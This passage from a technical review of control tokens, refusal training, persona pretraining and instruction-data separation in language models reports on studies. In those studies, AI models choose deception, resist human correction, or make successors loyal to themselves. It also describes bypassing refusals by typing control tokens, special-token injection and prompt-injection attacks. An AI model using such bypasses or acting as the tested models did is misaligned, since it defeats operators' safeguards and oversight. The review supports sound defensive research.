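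Higher scores took far longer programs. The base version of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score of 58.4%. After its developers' post-training, the model reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely improved its score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training makes existing performance much easier to reach. But the higher top score suggests it may also add performance the base model lacked. Their method can't settle this, because there may be a better program for the base model that nobody has found. The post-training data also included GSM8K's training problems, which makes the two scores harder to compare.

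### What reinforcement learning adds

Most of the recent dispute concerns reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes a group of attempts at each problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. In GRPO, a widely used method, each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of four attempts succeeds, its advantage is 1.73 and each failed attempt's is −0.58. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

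Researchers often measure ability with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct, pass@1 is 1%, but pass@256 is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. Reinforcement learning could raise pass@1 a great deal without making any new problem solvable.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that the reasoning in the trained models' answers was already among the things their base models could produce, and that the range of solvable problems often shrank during training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a small example, using 29 problems that a maths model got wrong before training and right afterwards. When the original model tried each problem 64 times, it solved all 29 at least once. *Select and Improve* (2026) also found that no new reasoning patterns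 emerged, and that the largest gains came from selecting among patterns in the pretraining data.

GRPO's formula helps explain this. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards equal the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) get around this with a few worked solutions. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve, trained it briefly on a teacher model's solutions, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models, compared with 0.5 points below for ordinary reinforcement learning. The new material came from the teacher, so this result doesn't show that rewards alone can supply it.

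The best evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model new strategies comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a model on an artificial grammar, so they knew exactly what it had seen. One rule might replace "ae" with "c" and another "bc" with "a". The model had to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens, which was too few to apply the rules one at a time on the harder problems. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, for example by turning "bae" straight into "a", although its pretraining data contained only single steps.

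The pretrained model might have solved these problems if it had been allowed longer answers, so part of what it learned was to answer more briefly. But the combined steps were new, and the model reused them on other problems. Abdulsalam and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning produced new combined skills only when the base model was already good enough at the separate ones, which fits both experiments.

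*Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns against treating pass@*k* as a perfect measure of what a base model can do, because a model can reach the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME maths competition, a common test in this research, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Base models may therefore have guessed the answers to some of the problems they "already solve".

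The strong form of the superficial alignment hypothesis is therefore wrong, since training after pretraining can build procedures that the base model practically never produces. The weaker form is well supported for style, tone and willingness to answer. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that, in a small OLMo model, a few supervised examples taught the form of an answer and reinforcement learning improved the reasoning. Harmlessness is mostly a choice among things the model can already write, so it is fairly easy to teach by fine-tuning, but the harmful alternatives probably remain in the model.

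### Refusal tokens

Plain instruction tuning sets the same default behaviour for everyone. A developer who wants an adjustable behaviour can add control tokens to the tuning data. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) does this for refusals, because customers may differ in how often they want a model to refuse.

Researchers tuned Llama 3 8B on general conversations plus about 10,000 refusals from the CoCoNot dataset. Every response began with one of two new tokens, "refuse" if it declined the request and "respond" if it didn't. In some versions, five tokens replaced "refuse", one each for requests that are unsafe, incomplete, impossible to settle, beyond what the model can do, or that treat the model as a person. Some versions also trained on about 1,000 requests that look like ones to refuse but are fine to answer.

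The token comes after the question, at the start of the response, so the loss covers it and the model learns to predict it. Its probability then serves as an estimate of whether the model should refuse. The developer chooses a threshold *T*, and the software inserts the "refuse" token whenever

*P*(refuse | question) > *T*.

If the probability is 0.3, the model refuses at a threshold of 0.1 and answers at 0.5. One example in the paper is the question "When did George Orwell write *The Invisible Man*?" The model replies that H. G. Wells wrote it when the threshold is low, but that Orwell wrote it in 1952 when the threshold is high.

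Jain and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 questions they should refuse and 379 they should answer. The F1 score in this table combines the share of refusals that were justified with the share of bad requests the model refused. A perfect score is 1.

| Training and setting | F1 | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| General conversations only | 0.644 | 1.3% |
| With refusals | 0.900 | 31.8% |
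| With refusals and a refusal token | 0.914 | 32.9% |
| With refusals and near misses | 0.918 | 18.2% |
| The same, with one refusal token | 0.940 | 13.3% |
| The same, with five refusal tokens | 0.935 | 11.6% |
| One token, threshold of 0.1 | 0.938 | 22.8% |
| Five tokens, threshold of 0.1 for two of them | 0.946 | 11.9% |

The token helped a little even before anyone adjusted a threshold, but the near misses did more to prevent needless refusals. Separate tokens gave finer control. Lowering the threshold for two weak categories raised their refusal rates from about 85% to 90% and 94% and hardly affected the answerable questions, whereas lowering it for the single token made the model refuse far more questions of every kind.

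The link between token and behaviour was strong but imperfect. After the single "refuse" token, an automated judge classed 1,019 of 1,048 responses as refusals. After "respond", it still classed 46 of 323 as refusals. Some of the mismatches come from the judge, since the model sometimes gave a disclaimer and then answered. But the general conversations had also taught the model to refuse some requests without any token. A model trained only on those conversations refused 55% of the unsafe requests, and suppressing the token can't remove refusals learned this way.

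In another experiment, training the model on 200 examples of refusing questions about recent events also made it refuse more questions on other subjects, including plain trivia. Pairing each refusal with a similar question that the model should answer limited this effect.

A user who could type the "respond" token at the end of a prompt might switch off a refusal. Jain and colleagues suggest that companies filter the token out of user input. Filtering works only if the company controls the software, because anyone with a copy of the weights can insert the token directly.

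### SteerLM's attribute labels

A refusal token has two values, but many qualities come in degrees, so SteerLM, which Dong, Wang and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses numerical ratings. *HelpSteer* (2023), which introduced a dataset for the method, describes the procedure. People rate a set of responses on qualities such as helpfulness and humour. A second model learns to predict these ratings and applies them to a larger dataset, on a scale from 0 to 4 in *HelpSteer*'s version. The developers then fine-tune the main model to write each response given the prompt and its ratings. A user can then ask for, say, helpfulness 4 and humour 0.

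These labels are part of the input, so the developer or user has to choose their values. Errors in the predicted ratings have the same effect as the misplaced "polite" tags in the earlier example.

*HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that nothing in the original method checks whether a response really has the requested ratings. Its revised method, SteerLM 2.0, uses Bayes' rule. For a prompt *x*, a response *y* and ratings *a*,

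*P*(*y* | *a*, *x*) ∝ *P*(*a* | *x*, *y*) · *P*(*y* | *x*).

Suppose two responses are equally likely without a label, and the rating model estimates a 0.6 chance that the first earns the requested ratings and a 0.2 chance that the second does. With the label, the first should be three times as likely as the second. SteerLM 2.0 samples several responses to each prompt and trains the model towards these proportions.

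Heavy use of labels can also damage the text. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) found that its modified version of SteerLM drifted far from the fine-tuned model it started from, and produced text to which that starting model assigned very low probability. The original SteerLM may not have this problem.

### Switches for reasoning

Some models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which often improves the answer but takes more time and money. Alibaba's technical report on its Qwen3 models (2025) describes a way to turn this reasoning on or off. After using reinforcement learning to train the models to reason at length, the developers fine-tuned them on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. A short command in the user's message or the system prompt indicated which kind would follow. In the examples without reasoning, the response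 began with an empty reasoning block, so software can also turn reasoning off by inserting that block.

The developers made reasoning the default by including training examples that had reasoning but no command. In training examples with several commands, the response follows the last one.

Developers can set the reasoning effort of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models (2025) to low, medium or high with a line of ordinary text in the system prompt. OpenAI trained the models to adjust the length of their reasoning to match. Pretraining teaches a model how the words "low" and "high" are ordinarily used, but not how much reasoning each setting should produce.

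These switches meet the conditions for a working control token, although they are ordinary text. The label varies between examples, it predicts a large difference in what follows, and the model has already learned both behaviours. A "safe" token taught in fine-tuning would likewise need examples of harmful text for contrast, which many developers would rather not train a model on.

### The methods compared

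The choice between these methods depends partly on whether the unwanted behaviour must be removed or only made rare. None of them reliably removes it. Instruction tuning makes it less likely by default, but Castillo and colleagues note that even harmless fine-tuning afterwards can weaken a model's safeguards. Korbak and colleagues found that tags worked better when they were used from the start of pretraining, but the model also learns from those tags what the unwanted text looks like.

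| Method | What changes | Data needed | If the label is missing | Is the unwanted behaviour still available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt in ordinary words | Only the input | None, or a few examples in the prompt | The model returns to its usual behaviour | Yes |
| Trained vector in a frozen model | One input vector | Hundreds to tens of thousands of prompts, with responses that show the behaviour | The model behaves exactly as it did before | Yes, to the same extent as before |
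| Tags in pretraining | All the weights | Labels for part or all of the corpus | The model imitates the untagged text, and may do badly with short prompts | Yes; an "unwanted" tag can even call it up unless the software blocks it |
| Tags in fine-tuning | Usually all the weights, starting from a trained model | Thousands of labelled responses, including contrasting ones | The result depends on the untagged examples; with refusal tokens, the model can supply the label itself | Yes, after the other tag or through a changed threshold |
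| Plain instruction tuning | Usually all the weights | From about 1,000 to millions of instructions with responses | There is no label to leave out, but the behaviour may be weaker without the chat template | Usually; it is less likely, but prompts or further training can bring it back |

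## Teaching the assistant token during pretraining

The marker that opens the assistant's turn usually gets its meaning during tuning, when the model is first trained on thousands of answers that follow it. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added an assistant token to the pretraining text, placing it before short comments in the voice they wanted the finished assistant to have. They then tested whether this earlier training still had an effect after tuning.

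The idea rests on a theory about personas, where a persona is whatever stays constant across one speaker's texts, such as values and style. A model can predict text better if it infers who is speaking, so pretraining should teach it to imitate many personas. According to the theory, tuning then builds the assistant from these personas, including their faults. Minder and colleagues wanted the corpus to contain one suitable persona, so that tuning could use it instead of combining several.

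### How the comments enter the text

The persona's values come from a written constitution of 35 short articles. Article 3.4, for example, allows people to influence others through evidence and argument, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses.

The classifier built for SafeLM rated every document in a 500-billion-token corpus for harm on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers selected all documents rated 3 or higher, plus a random set of lower-rated ones with the same number of tokens. These made up 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the corpus.

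For each selected document, a program picked a random point in the text. A Qwen model read the constitution and the document up to that point, then wrote a first-person comment, which the paper calls a reflection, citing relevant articles by number. For example, after a sales guide that recommends shaming customers into buying, a reflection might cite article 3.4 and object that shame gives nobody a reason to buy. Reflections average 53 tokens.

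During training, the model reads the start of the document, the assistant token, the reflection, and then the rest of the document. The loss covers everything except the assistant token. The rest of the document can't attend to the reflection, and its position numbers continue as if the reflection weren't there, so the token affects only the reflection.

The token makes up about one in 10,000 tokens of the corpus. It is very informative about what comes next, because the text after it is always a comment on the document rather than the document's next sentence.

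The tuning data consisted of 300,000 short conversations, 90% of them general requests and 10% related to safety. The Qwen model wrote all the answers in the persona's voice, again with article numbers, and every answer followed the same assistant token as in pretraining. Minder and colleagues call the resulting link between the pretrained persona and the tuned assistant "persona binding".

### Five versions of each model

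They trained five versions at each of two sizes, 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens:

| Version | Pretraining |
|---|---|
| Plain | No reflections |
| Filtered | No reflections, and no loss on documents rated as harmful |
| Early | Reflections throughout |
| Late | Reflections only in the final stage, while the learning rate falls to zero |
| Early and late | Reflections throughout, and the same ones again in the final stage |

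All five versions then went through the same tuning. The plain and filtered versions got the assistant token just before tuning, so they had no earlier training on it.

The early and late versions trained on the same documents and reflections. In its final stage, the late version trained again on the annotated documents, with the loss computed only on the reflections. At the larger size, this stage took about 73,000 steps instead of the usual 25,000 because the researchers didn't pack short documents together. The late version's weaker results therefore can't be due to too few steps, but they might be due to the falling learning rate, which made each weight update smaller.

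The filtered version is a poor test of filtering because the filter also removed a lot of harmless text. When Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked 975 documents that the classifier had given the highest harm rating, it judged 61% of them harmless.

### Constitution questions and moral dilemmas

To test whether the models had learned the constitution, the researchers used 678 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, nearly all drafted by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. One question is how a town should get more households to join a composting scheme. The options are to enrol everyone automatically, hand out gifts before asking for a pledge, tell people that most of their neighbours already take part, or publish the real figures on waste. Only the last fits article 3.4. The models answered without seeing the constitution. At the larger size, the early version got 66.7% right and the plain version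 55.2%, compared with 25% for guessing.

A second test used moral dilemmas that neither the reflections nor the tuning data had targeted. In one, an AI finds fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug. It can report them, or hide them so that patients keep access to the drug. The score is the share of dilemmas in which the model picks an action labelled as risky, such as deception. Many of the dataset's original labels were wrong, so the researchers used only dilemmas whose labels passed a new check.

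The table gives the early version's advantage in percentage points:

| Test | Over plain, 1.7B | Over plain, 3B | Over late, 1.7B | Over late, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All constitution questions | 11 | 11.5 | 9 | Similar to 1.7B |
| The 217 hardest questions | 6 | 18 | 7 | 14 |
| Moral dilemmas | 2.2 | 18.2 | 4 | 19 |

At the larger model size, early reflections produced a large improvement on the dilemmas, but late reflections gave none over the plain model. The models given early reflections also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest.

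Minder and colleagues conclude that starting early helps more at larger scale. This may be right, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the larger models also differed in how much text they were trained on. The benefit also didn't extend to every kind of risk. On dilemmas about resisting human correction, the plain model made the fewest risky choices.

The scoring method limits what these results show about behaviour. On the constitution questions, the tuned models picked whichever option came first about 95% of the time. The researchers therefore presented each question in all four rotations and added up the log-probabilities the models gave each option.

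Suppose a model choosing between X and Y gives X a probability of 0.82 when X is listed first and 0.33 when it is listed second. Y gets 0.67 when listed first and 0.18 when listed second. The option listed first is more likely in both orders. But the log-probabilities for X add up to −1.3 and those for Y to −2.1, so the method records X as the answer. The score reflects a real leaning towards X, but someone who asked the question once would get whichever option they had listed first. The researchers also scored the dilemmas by log-probability, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they answer freely.

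### Harmful requests

Resistance to harmful requests followed a different pattern. The researchers tested it with eight sets of attacks, ranging from direct requests to prompts that another model revised over several rounds, and had a judge model grade sampled written answers. All three versions with reflections complied less often than the plain and filtered ones. The late and early-and-late versions did better than the early one, so adding reflections at the end was enough. All versions refused harmless requests about equally often, which means the gain didn't come from refusing more of everything.

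Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety examples in the tuning data from 0% to 60%. Larger shares made the models more resistant to harmful requests, with most of the gain coming from the first 5%, but had little effect on the constitution questions or the dilemmas. This fits the earlier evidence that refusing harmful requests is fairly easy to teach after pretraining. It also suggests that a "safe" token meant only to trigger refusals doesn't need to be in the corpus from the start.

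### How the persona reaches the assistant

Before tuning, the early version hardly differed from the plain one. It scored 52.1% on the constitution questions, compared with 49.3% for the plain version, a gap that could easily be due to chance. On the dilemmas, the gap was 2.8 points. Most of the difference appeared only after both versions went through the same tuning.

The researchers gave the untuned models these questions as plain text, without a chat template. The prompts probably also lacked the assistant token. If so, a small gap is what we would expect from a control token, because the persona had appeared in training only after the token and the model was unlikely to answer in that voice without it.

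The article numbers provide the best evidence that something carried over from pretraining. For each of five articles, Minder and colleagues removed every tuning example that cited it, tuned the models on the rest, and gave them prompts that would normally call for that article. The plain model never cited the missing article, since it had never seen it. The early version still cited it, on average at 21% of the rate it reached with the full tuning data. The one article that the early version never cited was also very rare in the pretraining reflections.

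This shows that the tuned assistant can draw on text that followed the token only in pretraining. It is weaker evidence about values, because a model can cite an article without acting on it. The tuning data also taught the models to cite articles in general, which made it easier for the early version to supply a number it had already learned.

### The token or the text after it

It is less clear whether the token itself makes the connection, though a preliminary report on the 1.7-billion-weight models suggested that it does. When the early version was tuned on ordinary answers with the same assistant token as in pretraining, attacks on it succeeded about 60% less often than on a plain model with the same tuning. When the chat template used a different assistant token, attacks succeeded 8% more often than on the plain model.

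The full paper tested the larger models and reached a different result. The researchers changed either the template or the style of the tuning answers, and compared how much each change helped the early and plain versions. For example, if answers in the persona's voice reduced risky choices by 20 points in the early version and by 5 in the plain one, the extra 15 points would be due to the pretraining. By this measure, matching the token had only a small effect. Matching the tuning answers to the persona gave the early version a clear extra gain on the dilemmas, but a much smaller one on the constitution questions and harmful requests.

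These findings don't directly contradict each other. The preliminary report measured only resistance to harmful requests, and the dilemma gain that depends on matching answers barely exists in the smaller models. The preliminary report also gives differences as relative reductions, while the full paper gives them in percentage points and uses a harder set of attacks. In the preliminary tests with matched answers, attacks succeeded 1.7% of the time on the early version and about 4.6% on the plain one. This is a 63% reduction but a gap of only about 3 percentage points, which a small absolute change could remove. A larger model may also be better at recognising the persona from its writing, whichever token comes first, though nobody has tested this explanation.

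Other experiments on the smaller models show that the text after the token matters a great deal. In one run, the researchers replaced the reflections with short summaries of each document, and in another they used third-person comments. Both versions scored close to the plain model on the constitution questions, although they resisted harmful requests slightly better. Using the token to introduce millions of summaries during pretraining evidently doesn't give the assistant the intended values.

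No version was trained on the first-person reflections without the token, so comparing the early and late versions shows only the combined effect of the token and the reflections. The reflections alone might have produced the same dilemma results, in which case the token was just a separator. The small effect of matching the token in the larger models makes this more plausible.

In a further test, the researchers took models already tuned with the chat template and replaced the template with a script of five plain question-and-answer exchanges, followed by the test question. The models' resistance to harmful requests collapsed, but their answers to the constitution questions and dilemmas barely changed. Refusals seem to depend on the template's markers, while the persona's choices extend to other formats. This independence from the token is useful to developers, but it also makes the behaviour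 harder to switch off by leaving the token out.

### Training after tuning

The early version kept its advantage after some further training. Minder and colleagues trained the tuned models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All versions got worse on the constitution questions and dilemmas, but those with early reflections stayed ahead. Resistance to harmful requests weakened more, and early reflections did not clearly protect it. Direct harmful requests succeeded about 2% of the time before the chemistry training and between 20% and 60% of the time afterwards, depending on the version. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data brought the rate back to about 2%.

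The experiments did not include reinforcement learning, which is a serious gap because some developers now use about as much computation for it as for pretraining. Reinforcement learning rewards whole answers for their results, so it could weaken the link between the assistant token and the persona if answers that don't fit the persona receive higher rewards.

### Other evidence on timing

If adding text late in training produces the same behaviour, developers can save a lot of money, because each attempt can start from an existing model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights and added synthetic news articles, stories and other documents about AI systems that face a temptation and make the right choice. The documents had no control token. They found that adding the documents late in training gave most of the benefit.

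The test questions offered a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action, such as an AI making its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The untuned model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time without the added documents and 9% of the time when they were included throughout training. The rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions from textbooks, for which the researchers had generated no matching documents.

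Tice and colleagues also trained versions with the documents added only in the last 9% or the last 1% of training. Before tuning, adding the documents later had a larger effect. After tuning, the misalignment rate was 13.2% with documents throughout and 15.2% with documents only in the last 1%, although the late version used about a tenth as much synthetic text. They trained each version only once, so the two-point difference could be due to chance.

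Tice and colleagues also found that adding documents about misbehaving AIs to early training raised the untuned model's misalignment rate from 45% to 51%. After tuning, however, that model was less misaligned than the one trained without the added documents. They suggest that tuning can correct a behaviour more easily if the model has already seen a lot of it.

Tice and colleagues' results may differ from those of Minder and colleagues because the added text was different. Many of the synthetic documents described AIs in situations very close to the test questions, whereas the reflections commented on ordinary web pages. A model may need longer to learn general values from scattered comments than to learn how AIs behave from direct examples. The two studies also used different tests and model sizes, so this is only a guess. Neither group tested reinforcement learning.

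The late version of the reflections resembles model spec midtraining, in which Li and others train a model, between pretraining and tuning, on documents about its intended values. They report that this improves alignment after tuning, which suggests that values don't have to be in the corpus from the beginning.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested a method with a control token. They introduced SafeLM's rewritten text, refusals and tag for unsafe content after 0%, 20% or 60% of a 600-billion-token training run. Until then, the models trained only on safe text, and a fourth model did so throughout.

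The best time to introduce the tag depended on how the models generated answers. With ordinary sampling, models that first saw the tag 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were usually the safest, both before and after instruction tuning. After further training on maths problems, starting at 20% was best. When the software instead used the tag's predicted probability to discard risky continuations, models trained with the tag from the start were generally safest, probably because this search relies on accurate predictions of the tag and those models had the most training in predicting it.

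Even the search method had an exception. Models that started at 20% or 60% held up much better than those that started at 0% against attacks that add an optimised string of tokens to a request. Minder and colleagues cite this study as evidence that earlier interventions make models more robust, but its results are mixed. An earlier start also meant more safety text in total, but the amount alone can't explain the results, because the models with the most safety text weren't always the safest.

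Evidence about subject knowledge favours an early start, provided there is enough data. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (DatologyAI, 2026) used 300 million tokens each of chemistry, music notation and mathematical proofs, and compared using each set only for fine-tuning with also mixing it into pretraining. In a model with a billion weights, mixing it in lowered the final loss on new text from the subject by 0.8% to 2.0%. When the set made up 5% of the pretraining data, the model went through it about 33 times, yet overfitted less during fine-tuning than a model being trained on it for the first time. The large amount of general text in pretraining apparently kept the model from memorising the set.

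*The Finetuner's Fallacy* found that it was better to introduce much smaller datasets later in pretraining, since starting early repeats the data too often. If behaviour works the same way, a developer with only a few thousand documents suitable for a "safe" label should add them near the end. Starting from the beginning would make sense only with far more labelled text, which is why Minder and colleagues had a model write 51 million reflections.

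## When the surrounding text pulls against the control

A control token in the ordinary text is one piece of evidence about what comes next. Every later token is also evidence, so two or three sentences can outweigh the control token. Suppose a classifier puts "safe" in front of documents, and 99% of the documents it labels really are harmless. A model that had learned these statistics perfectly would start with odds of 99 to 1 that the document is harmless. If each later token is 1.2 times as likely in harmful text as in harmless text, each one divides those odds by 1.2. After 26 tokens the odds are below even, and after 50 they are about 92 to 1 in favour of harmful text.

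Even a label that was never wrong in training may not withstand every context, because the model saw no examples of the label and the surrounding text conflicting. A control that no context can override has to be enforced from outside the model. For example, software can set a token's probability to zero, as Korbak and colleagues did with their tags. But this blocks only particular tokens, and most unwanted behaviour can be written with many different ones.

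A long context also weakens the control token through the attention calculation. Suppose one attention component gives the control token a score of 5 and every other position a score of 0. Softmax then gives the control token 60% of the weight when there are 100 other positions, but only 1.5% when there are 10,000. Layers can learn larger scores to compensate, but a single token at the start of a long conversation still has to share the weight with many others.

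Castillo and colleagues use the term "context momentum" for a conflict between the most likely next token and the one the developers would want. They cite research that found it was a major factor in a successful attack on one of Anthropic's Claude models. How reliably a control token works depends on who can write it, how strongly the model responds to it, and whether its training covered the situation.

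### Who can write the token

If users could type a control token, they could reverse the control without a persuasive context. The markers in Mistral's later chat formats exist only as token numbers, so nobody can type them.

But many tokenizers accept a written form of each special token. According to the *Transformers documentation*, Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library keeps the tokenizer from splitting special tokens. This helps when a developer writes out a template by hand, but is harmful if the same program then processes a user's message that contains a marker's written form. In *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, Willison (2024) reports a warning about this from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compares it to SQL injection, an old type of attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. The library's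 *split_special_tokens* setting makes the tokenizer treat a typed marker as ordinary text.

OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, has a stricter default. In the copy of its source code hosted by GeneNetwork, the encoding function stops with an error if the text contains the written form of a special token, unless the developer has explicitly allowed that token. According to the comments in the code, this is because people could use special tokens to trick a model into unwanted behaviour.

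Developers can also delete the written forms from user text before the tokenizer sees it. They have to repeat this until nothing changes, because a deletion can create a new match. For instance, deleting "cat" from "ccatat" leaves "cat".

These measures protect only the token. Users can still write text that resembles what usually follows a marker, and the model may respond to the resemblance. Willison reports that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that models give more weight to a passage's style than to the tags that identify its source.

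### Marking instructions apart from data

Many programs give a language model instructions together with text from someone else, such as an email to summarise. If the email contains its own instruction, the model may follow it. This problem is called prompt injection. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares it to a weakness in early telephone networks, which carried control signals on the same line as the callers' voices. People made free calls using a toy whistle from a cereal box that happened to produce the right tone. The lasting fix was to move the control signals to a separate channel.

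StruQ comes close to this with special tokens. A program takes the instruction and the data separately, filters the data, and puts reserved tokens around each part. The model then needs training to respond to those tokens, so Chen and colleagues fine-tuned base models on ordinary instruction examples, with an extra instruction inserted into the data part of up to half of them. The target answer always ignored the extra instruction. Without these altered examples, a model learns to follow instructions wherever they appear.

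The reserved tokens' starting vectors made a big difference to the quality of the answers. Each vector started as a copy of the one for the word or symbol the token replaced, such as "instruction". Fine-tuning wasn't enough to learn the vectors from scratch.

StruQ cut the success rate of attacks written by hand to 2% or less, from as high as 96% on the undefended models. An automated attack with no access to the model's internals still succeeded 9% of the time on Llama, down from 97%, and 36% on Mistral, down from 100%. Another, with access to the gradients, still succeeded more than half the time on both. Chen and colleagues suggest that their generic training examples don't prepare a model for injections tailored to each request. StruQ hardly changed the quality of ordinary answers.

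With StruQ, the model still has to infer from nearby markers which part a token belongs to. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead marks every data token by rotating its input vector by 90 degrees, which is possible because the software has a record of which text is data. It splits each vector into pairs of numbers and turns each pair (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*), so (0.3, −0.2) becomes (0.2, 0.3). The rotated vector keeps its length and is at right angles to the original, because *a* × (−*b*) + *b* × *a* = 0. All the data tokens get the same rotation, so their vectors keep the same relations to each other. The method adds no weights, whereas learning a second vector for every token would double the size of the input table.

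Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned several base models on about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples that included no attacks. To measure how well a model separates instructions from data, they put an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of the input. A model scores well if it carries out the instruction in the first case but not in the second. The rotation raised the score by 12.3 points for one Llama 2 model and by 44.1 points for Mistral 7B, compared with the same models trained with special markers and an explanatory prompt.

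It also reduced successful injections, though by less than you might expect from these scores. On one set of injections hidden in text, the average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On another set, it fell only from 45% to 36%, and on one of the four tests where the user was the attacker, it didn't fall at all.

The best evidence that the rotation caused the improvement comes from a small intervention on a trained model. When the researchers gave the injected instruction unrotated vectors and changed nothing else, the model followed it almost twice as often. A learned offset, an older method that adds the same vector to every data token, also made data easy to recognise in the first layers. But later layers lost much of this information, and on average the offset hardly reduced how often injections succeeded.

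Both methods require software that can identify in advance which text is data. This is easy for an email program but harder in a chat, where a user's message can contain both a request and a document. Zverev and colleagues tested only single exchanges. Both methods address only whose instructions the model should follow. If a developer puts "safe" in the instruction part, the rotation helps stop an email from overriding it, but it doesn't teach the model what "safe" means.

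### MANCELLE

Castillo and colleagues designed MANCELLE so that the labels never enter the text. The larger version of the model has about 3 billion weights. The labels describe the meaning of the coming text and come from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down another model's hidden states into many features. Only a few features are active on any one token, and many of the features correspond to a recognisable topic or style.

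The researchers started with 65,536 features of a Google Gemma model. They discarded those that were very rare, very common or hard to interpret, with another language model as the judge. They then grouped features with similar descriptions and kept the groups that best covered the corpus. This left 844 labels, which together stand for 7,208 features. When people checked 150 of the judge's decisions, they agreed with about 80%.

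A program cut each training document into segments of roughly 256 tokens and ran each segment through Gemma separately to find which labels applied. MANCELLE received a random number of the strongest labels, up to 48, and a random number of labels marked as absent. Varying these numbers kept MANCELLE from depending on a fixed number of labels.

The labels go into an encoder, a separate stack of 27 layers. Another 27 layers process the text and use the encoder's output, but no information flows back, so the text cannot change the vectors that represent the labels. The text layers attend to the labels in a separate step that includes only the labels for the current segment, so a longer conversation does not reduce the labels' attention weight. The text can still outweigh the labels in the final prediction, because the text layers combine both sources.

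Splicing teaches those layers to rely on the labels. At 15% of the boundaries between segments, about 63 million places, the researchers replaced the continuation with one from elsewhere. A page about volcanoes might continue with tax law. The earlier text then doesn't help predict the new topic, but the labels describe it correctly. At these places, the labels marked as absent were those that would have best fitted the original continuation. In a comparison of smaller models, splicing made steering 12.2% stronger at the maximum setting and had no effect on fluency.

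In normal use, nobody has labels for text that doesn't exist yet, so MANCELLE predicts the labels for each segment from the previous segment, then uses them to write the segment. The predicted labels are meant to let the model write without an operator and still have a control channel. In principle, they can't improve its text predictions, because they contain nothing that wasn't already in the text.

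A developer steers the model by replacing some or all of the predicted labels. The developer can fit the new labels by comparing 72 texts that show a concept with 72 that don't, or write a one-sentence description that a small trained program converts into labels.

### How well the steering held

Castillo and colleagues tested steering with concepts unrelated to the question. In one test, MANCELLE had to explain why Kobe beef is so expensive while the labels called for loans and mortgages. It wrote that the cost was "as hefty as the balance on a high-interest corporate loan". A language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, and separately for fluency and for relevance to the question. Human raters gave the same concept score as the scoring model 60% of the time, and the same score as each other 54% of the time.

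Before any attack, fitted labels steered MANCELLE about as strongly as a written instruction steered two models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B. Those two models had trained on more than 20 times as much text as MANCELLE, and their replies were more fluent.

The researchers also built two baselines by fine-tuning Pythia, an older base model of similar size, on the same steered conversations they had used to tune MANCELLE. But for these baselines they wrote the concept into the prompt, in one as an instruction and in the other as a list of labels with levels, as in SteerLM.

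An automated attacker that could see only the replies then tried to remove the concept by adding text to the question. The table gives average concept scores over 50 concepts:

| Method | Before the attack | After the attack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE, fitted labels | 1.33 | 1.23 | 92% |
| MANCELLE, written description | 1.16 | 1.02 | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, prompt | 1.24 | 0.32 | 26% |
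| SmolLM3-3B, prompt | 1.22 | 0.24 | 19% |
| Fine-tuned Pythia, instruction in the prompt | 1.66 | 1.41 | 85% |
| Fine-tuned Pythia, labels in the prompt | 1.26 | 0.92 | 73% |

The attack removed almost all of the prompt's effect on the two prompted models. This is a larger loss than the percentages show, because the judge gives replies a score of nearly 0.3 without steering. The two models' replies also became more fluent as the concept disappeared.

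However, the steering instruction and the attacker's text were both in the user's message, with the attacker's text second. An instruction-tuned model is supposed to follow a user who changes their mind. The test therefore shows that an instruction in the user's message is easy to override, but not how well the same instruction would withstand the attack in a system prompt that the model had learned to prioritise.

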